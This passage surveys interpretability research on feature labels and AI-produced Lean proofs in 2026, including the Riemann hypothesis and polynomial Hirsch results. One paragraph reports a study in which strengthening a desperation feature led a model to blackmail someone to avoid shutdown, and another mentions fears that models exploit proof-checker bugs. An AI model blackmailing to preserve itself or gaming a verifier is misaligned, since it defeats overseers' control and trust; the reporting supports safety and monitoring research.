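Weatherby and colleagues mainly compare the search for representations to intelligence testing. In the early twentieth century, the psychologists Charles Spearman and Cyril Burt used factor analysis, a way of summarising correlations, to reduce scores from many different tests to a single number. They then treated this number as a measurement of general intelligence, which they took to be a real thing in the head. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould later objected that the same mathematics will produce a factor from any set of measurements. Weatherby and colleagues suggest trying it on oak trees, boat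 speeds, cat whiskers and film reviews. In their view, researchers who find "internal representations" in a network are in much the same position, and can't agree on what a representation is or how to find one.

This is a serious objection to any finding based only on correlation. A probe can recover a concept that the network never uses, and a fluent description can make a statistical pattern sound like a thought. New words might make the problem worse, because naming a pattern encourages people to think of it as a real thing.

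The objection is weaker when researchers can change the supposed thing and predict what will happen. Spearman couldn't turn down a person's general intelligence and watch their test scores fall. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes such an experiment on two features that seemed to represent the colour green. When researchers suppressed one and asked for the colour of grass, the model answered "red". Suppressing the other had no effect on that question, but it made the model give the code for blue when asked for the code that computers use for green. So both features were real, in the sense that each had a predictable effect, but the obvious label was too broad for the second.

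Such labels can be very unreliable. The researchers collected ten groups of similar-looking features and had Claude Opus 4.7 rank the members of each group by how likely they were to affect the model's answer to a particular question. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing would average 0.5, Opus scored 0.457 when given only the texts that most activated each feature, which are the usual basis for labelling. Its score improved to 0.355 when it was also given the words each feature promotes and the later features it is connected to.

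The mistake could matter a great deal for safety. The same researchers found several features related to desperation. They strengthened them one at a time while Claude Haiku 4.5 was in a simulated scenario where it could blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. Only one of the features led the model to blackmail. The others appeared to concern talking about desperation, so a monitor that relied on the label alone could have been watching the wrong features.

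## Proofs found by AI in 2026 and whether people understand them

Nobody can check a network's internal state by looking at it, so researchers build translators for it. Mathematics offers another way to trust a machine, because software can check every step of a proof, whoever wrote it. People can be certain that an AI system has proved a theorem before anyone understands the proof. This happened in November 2026 with the Riemann hypothesis, then one of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

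### What Lean checks

Lean is a language for writing mathematics so precisely that a computer can check it. A theorem in Lean has two parts, a statement and a proof. A small program called the kernel accepts the proof only if every step follows from the axioms, the definitions and the earlier steps.

Lean's kernel can't check whether a formal statement is the one a mathematician had in mind. Kevin Buzzard gives an example in the Xena blog's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). He writes a line of Lean that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. But in Lean, zero is a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean accepts it as a meaningful statement but would reject any attempted proof. A mistake that made the statement too easy would be more dangerous, because the kernel would then accept a valid proof of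 the wrong theorem.

So a person still has to read the statement, which can be a lot of work. The AI company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose human proof fills hundreds of articles. To be sure the Lean version states the right theorem, someone would have to check about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. He also looked at the 722 papers that OpenAI released in October 2026. Of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main result.

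The kernel is also software and can have bugs. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) explains that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, and that some people feared a model might exploit one instead of proving its theorem. He had seen models try this only when someone asked them to. As a precaution, Lean users run important proofs through several checkers written by different programmers. Breitner wrote one that comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false theorem.

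None of these checks explains why a theorem is true. For example, the first n odd numbers add up to n², as in 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16. One complete proof is that this holds for n = 1, and adding the next odd number, 2n + 1, to n² gives (n + 1)², so it holds for every n. Another proof starts with n² dots in a square and adds the next odd number as an L-shaped border along two sides, which makes a square one dot wider. Lean would accept either proof, once someone had written the second in symbols, but most people learn more from the second about why the sums are squares.

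### The four colour theorem and Thurston's view

Mathematicians had faced this problem before. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no neighbouring regions share a colour. They reduced the infinitely many possible maps to a finite list of cases, which was too long to check by hand, so they used a computer. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026) recounts what followed. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that relying on the computer brought an empirical element into mathematics. Four mathematicians published a simpler proof in 1997, which still needed a computer, and in 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version that a kernel like Lean's could check. Gonthier's work removed the doubt about Appel and Haken's program, but it did not help people understand why four colours are enough.

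In his 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*, the topologist William Thurston argued that mathematicians exist to advance human understanding. He thought the controversy over the four colour theorem came from a wish to understand it more than from doubt. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, puts reliability first, perhaps because of his own experience. When Thomas Hales submitted a long, computer-assisted proof about the densest way to stack balls, the referees would say only that they were 99% certain of it, and he led a project to formalise the proof that finished in 2014.

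The two views differ on whether legibility reduces performance. If the goal is to establish true theorems, requiring readable proofs can only shrink the set of acceptable solutions. For Thurston, an unreadable proof would have achieved only part of the goal, so a system that produces one already scores lower.

### Two routes to an Olympiad medal

DeepMind's AlphaProof started with human proofs and then learned to generate its own through reinforcement learning in Lean. It earned a reward when Lean accepted a proof, whether or not a person could follow it. In July 2024, AlphaProof and a second system for geometry attempted the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. A year later, Google DeepMind and OpenAI attempted it with language models that read the problems and wrote their proofs in English.

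| System | Language of the proofs | Score out of 42 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 (2024) | Formal languages, mainly Lean | 28 (silver level) | Minutes for one problem, up to three days for others |
| Gemini Deep Think (2025) | English | 35 (gold level) | Within the contest's 4.5-hour sessions |
| OpenAI's experimental model (2025) | English | 35 (gold level) | Two sessions of 4.5 hours |

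The 2024 score was one point short of gold. AlphaProof solved three problems, including the hardest, which only five human contestants solved. Experts translated the problems into Lean for it by hand. While working on a hard problem, AlphaProof generated variations of that problem and trained on them until it found a solution.

The 2025 results show that a model can reach gold level while reasoning in ordinary language. But the models scored 35 points, exactly the cutoff for gold, and several students had perfect scores. The comparison also doesn't show that English is a better medium than Lean, because the English-writing models had the benefit of another year of progress. Harmonic, another AI company, reported that its system Aristotle solved five of the six problems in 2025 with proofs in Lean, though Aristotle didn't rely on Lean alone, since it planned its proofs partly in ordinary language.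 The times are also hard to compare, because a company can run many attempts in parallel and finish sooner without using less computation.

The contest can't show whether human language holds back a system at its best, because its organisers choose problems that a talented teenager can solve in an afternoon. Every problem therefore has a short proof that people can follow. Such a proof is among the best possible answers, so by the subset argument, requiring a readable proof doesn't lower the maximum score. Testing whether language holds a system back would require problems that people hadn't solved.

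### Counterexamples and the polynomial Hirsch conjecture

By December 2026 AI had solved many such problems. According to De Toffoli and Duede's *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about the flow of fluids, in September. It released hundreds of other results in October, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis came in November. Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis are two of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, of which mathematicians had previously solved only one, the Poincaré conjecture.

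One famous case appears to fit the suspicion that AI mostly wins by searching for counterexamples, which would require speed more than insight. According to the Jacobian conjecture, a formula that turns each point in space into another point never sends two points to the same place if it uses only polynomials and stretches volumes by the same non-zero factor everywhere. In July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge posted a counterexample in three dimensions. It fitted in a single post on X, as Monash Lens' *hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx* describes, so other mathematicians could easily check it with ordinary algebra, without knowing how anyone would think of it.

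But AI has also proved conjectures and found new methods. *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False* (Kalai, 2026) lists two such results that OpenAI released in November. One is a proof of the sunflower conjecture, which limits how many sets of a given size a collection can have before some of them form a "sunflower", a group in which every two sets share the same elements. The other is an algorithm for linear programming, the task of finding the best plan within given limits, such as the cheapest delivery schedule. The algorithm needs a manageable number of arithmetic steps however many digits the numbers in the problem have.

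Even a counterexample can require a long theoretical argument, as with the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. It concerns polytopes, which are flat-sided shapes in any number of dimensions. On a cube, a path of at most three edges connects any two corners. In 1957 Warren Hirsch asked whether any two corners of a polytope can always be connected by a path with no more edges than the number of faces minus the number of dimensions, which for the cube is 6 − 3 = 3. In 2010 Francisco Santos found a polytope that exceeds this limit by 5%. Mathematicians then asked whether some polynomial in the numbers of faces and dimensions, such as their product, could serve as a limit instead.

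In November 2026 an OpenAI model proved that no polynomial in the number of facets bounds the distance between a polytope's corners. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, Huiberts calls the result remarkably strong because the distances stay too long even if a path may cross certain larger faces in one step. She adds that an AI system she asked put the smallest polytope in the construction at 10^(10^19) dimensions, a number with about ten billion billion digits. A computer could never find such a shape by trying examples, so the proof has to reason about it in general terms.

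Sophie Huiberts, who works on this subject, wrote that she had not looked at the proof but believed it because it came with a Lean certificate. She could still explain what the theorem means for the simplex method, a standard way to do linear programming. The textbook version moves from corner to corner of a polytope, so the theorem implies that it must take an enormous number of steps on some problems. The versions that companies use change the limits slightly as they go. Huiberts and her colleagues had already proved that these changes keep the number of steps manageable, so she needed only the new theorem's statement to conclude that they provably make the method faster.

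*OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the model wrote its own readable version of the proof, a 57-page preprint. People had only begun to study the preprint by the end of November. Gil Kalai, who led a public collaboration in 2010 that failed to settle the conjecture, was especially happy to see it refuted. He writes that Jesús De Loera, who emailed him the news, was planning an online seminar on the new results.

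### The Riemann hypothesis

Prime numbers look irregular, but a smooth formula estimates how many there are up to any number x. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and the formula gives about 78,628, which is 130 too many. The Riemann hypothesis implies that this error never grows much faster than the square root of x, which is 1,000 when x is a million.

The hypothesis itself is about the zeta function,

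ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …,

which mathematicians extend to nearly all complex numbers s. Apart from some zeros that are easy to find, it holds that ζ(s) = 0 only where the real part of s is exactly 1/2. Each zero adds a wave to the error in the prime count. If the zero has real part 0.7, the height of its wave grows roughly like x^0.7, which is far too fast.

OpenAI had announced a weaker result, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, in a preprint on September 30. *The Waring-Goldbach problem in short intervals under the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains that this hypothesis requires only that all the zeros have real parts below some fixed number less than 1. OpenAI's model proved it for 7/8. For x = 10^24, that limits the error to roughly 10^21, while the full hypothesis limits it to roughly 10^12.

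On November 20 Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. It covers the full hypothesis and its generalisation to a family of related functions. He published a four-page note and 17,374,215 lines of Lean, but no written proof, because he hadn't yet mastered the mathematics surrounding the argument.

Volunteers verified the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis within a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks that Buzzard had proposed the week before. The statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, where experts had examined it. Dozens of people compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem proved was the one in Mathlib. Several checkers accepted the proof, and one of them checked all of it in 28 minutes, according to Sutherland's *Verification files for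 the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide, divides the argument into three steps:

1. Number theory supplies a ceiling. The proof constructs certain weighted sums over primes and shows that they stay below a limit only slightly larger than √x, throughout very long ranges of x. It does not need a matching floor.
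2. Analysis shows that a zero with a real part above 1/2 would break through the ceiling. If the ceiling is x^0.55 and a zero has real part 0.7, then at x = 10^20 the ceiling is 10^11 and the wave is about 10^14 high. A standard tool called the Mellin transform separates the effect of this zero from the rest.
3. The zeros come in mirror-image pairs around 1/2, so a zero at 0.3 would require another at 0.7. Since none lie to the right of 1/2, none lie to the left either.

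The second and third steps are fairly standard. The first is the difficult one, and it uses long chains of theta lifts, which turn one kind of highly symmetric function into another, along with other established tools from number theory.

Fukui writes that Alpöge also started from a familiar idea, setting out to adapt Stepanov's method, which mathematicians have used since the late 1960s to prove a version of the Riemann hypothesis in which polynomials replace whole numbers. The method bounds the number of points on a certain curve by constructing a polynomial that has a repeated zero at each point. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repeats, so if each point accounts for five of them, there can be at most 20 points. This also gives only an upper limit, and a separate argument supplies the rest of the proof.

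The ideas in Claude's proof were recognisable, at least in outline. Tony Zador reports in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that mathematicians have so far found nothing in the proof that goes beyond existing kinds of mathematics. In March the mathematician Terence Tao had said that such a problem would probably need either a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between existing areas. The proof may well contain a new connection, since it draws on many areas. Zador, who points out that he is not a mathematician, compares Claude's approach to the brute-force search that Deep Blue used in chess. The comparison may fit how Claude looked for the proof, but the proof itself has a plan that a person can summarise in three steps.

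### Reading the Riemann proof

The length of the Lean code made the proof seem more alien than it was. Lean proofs by AI can be enormous even when people have understood the theorem for decades. In September, Claude had needed over 13 million lines to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles and Richard Taylor proved in the 1990s. Alpöge had also made no effort to be brief. He claimed in his note that a written version would take more than 250,000 pages. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge later called this figure a joke, put the true length at 60,000 pages, and expected most of it to be unnecessary.

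He was right that most of the Lean code was unnecessary. On November 25 Luke Sernau, with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines. After Claude had found the proof, they also made an edition for readers. Making the code readable brought it to about 300,000 lines, roughly four times as long, but didn't change what it proved.

Turning the code into ordinary mathematics was slower. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a guide that Michael Rubinstein wrote with the help of three AI systems. The first version, published the day after the announcement, had 164 pages, and the next day's had 265. The guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, which it breaks down into thirteen assumptions, none of them proved outright. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gave a much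 shorter derivation on December 2, but it also leaves an arithmetic estimate unproved. Twelve days after the announcement, both readable accounts still lacked a full proof of the hardest part.

Hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a lecture hall in Cambridge on December 1 to hear Jack Thorne talk about the proof, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. A week earlier, Buzzard had said, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

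Human experts had made faster progress with the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported on October 19, less than three weeks after OpenAI's preprint, that they had unpacked that proof, unlike other recent AI proofs. Having a preprint to read from the first day probably helped. But the theorem is also weaker, and two weeks is too short to judge how long the full proof will take.

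Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, suggests that the proof may be mathematics' equivalent of AlphaGo's move 37. Like AlphaGo, Claude first learned from people, in its case from human mathematics. Rubinstein's guide surveys the published results that the Lean proof uses. The proof therefore shows that a model trained on a great deal of human mathematics can solve a problem that mathematicians had been unable to solve since 1859, but it doesn't show what a system could do without human examples.

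### Whether people have to understand a proof

De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof has to be something people can share and follow, and has to give them insight. By this definition, the Lean code is not a proof. They have identified what many mathematicians find missing, but their definition doesn't make the theorem less certain. The definition would also be awkward to apply, since the same 76,000 lines would become a proof once someone understood them.

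Other mathematicians can already use the theorem. Many papers in number theory prove results assuming the generalised Riemann hypothesis. *The Waring-Goldbach problem in short intervals*, which studies how to write numbers as sums of powers of primes, is one of them. It was updated after Alpöge's announcement to note that its main theorem no longer needs the assumption if one accepts the Lean proof, but out of caution it keeps the conditional wording for now.

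However, a certified statement doesn't give people the method, which they would need to attack a different problem themselves. Under Michie's standard, a machine's learning counts most when it makes people better at the task, and the Riemann proof has not yet met that standard. Tao wants mathematicians to give less credit for proving something first and more for what he calls proof digestion, which includes explaining and checking results. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Tao's aim that each theorem should be "given its right proof rather than its first proof".

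Formal proofs can help with this if people write them with readers in mind. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large, coordinated effort to put mathematics into Lean but are deeply concerned by calls to do it as fast as possible. They write that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage.
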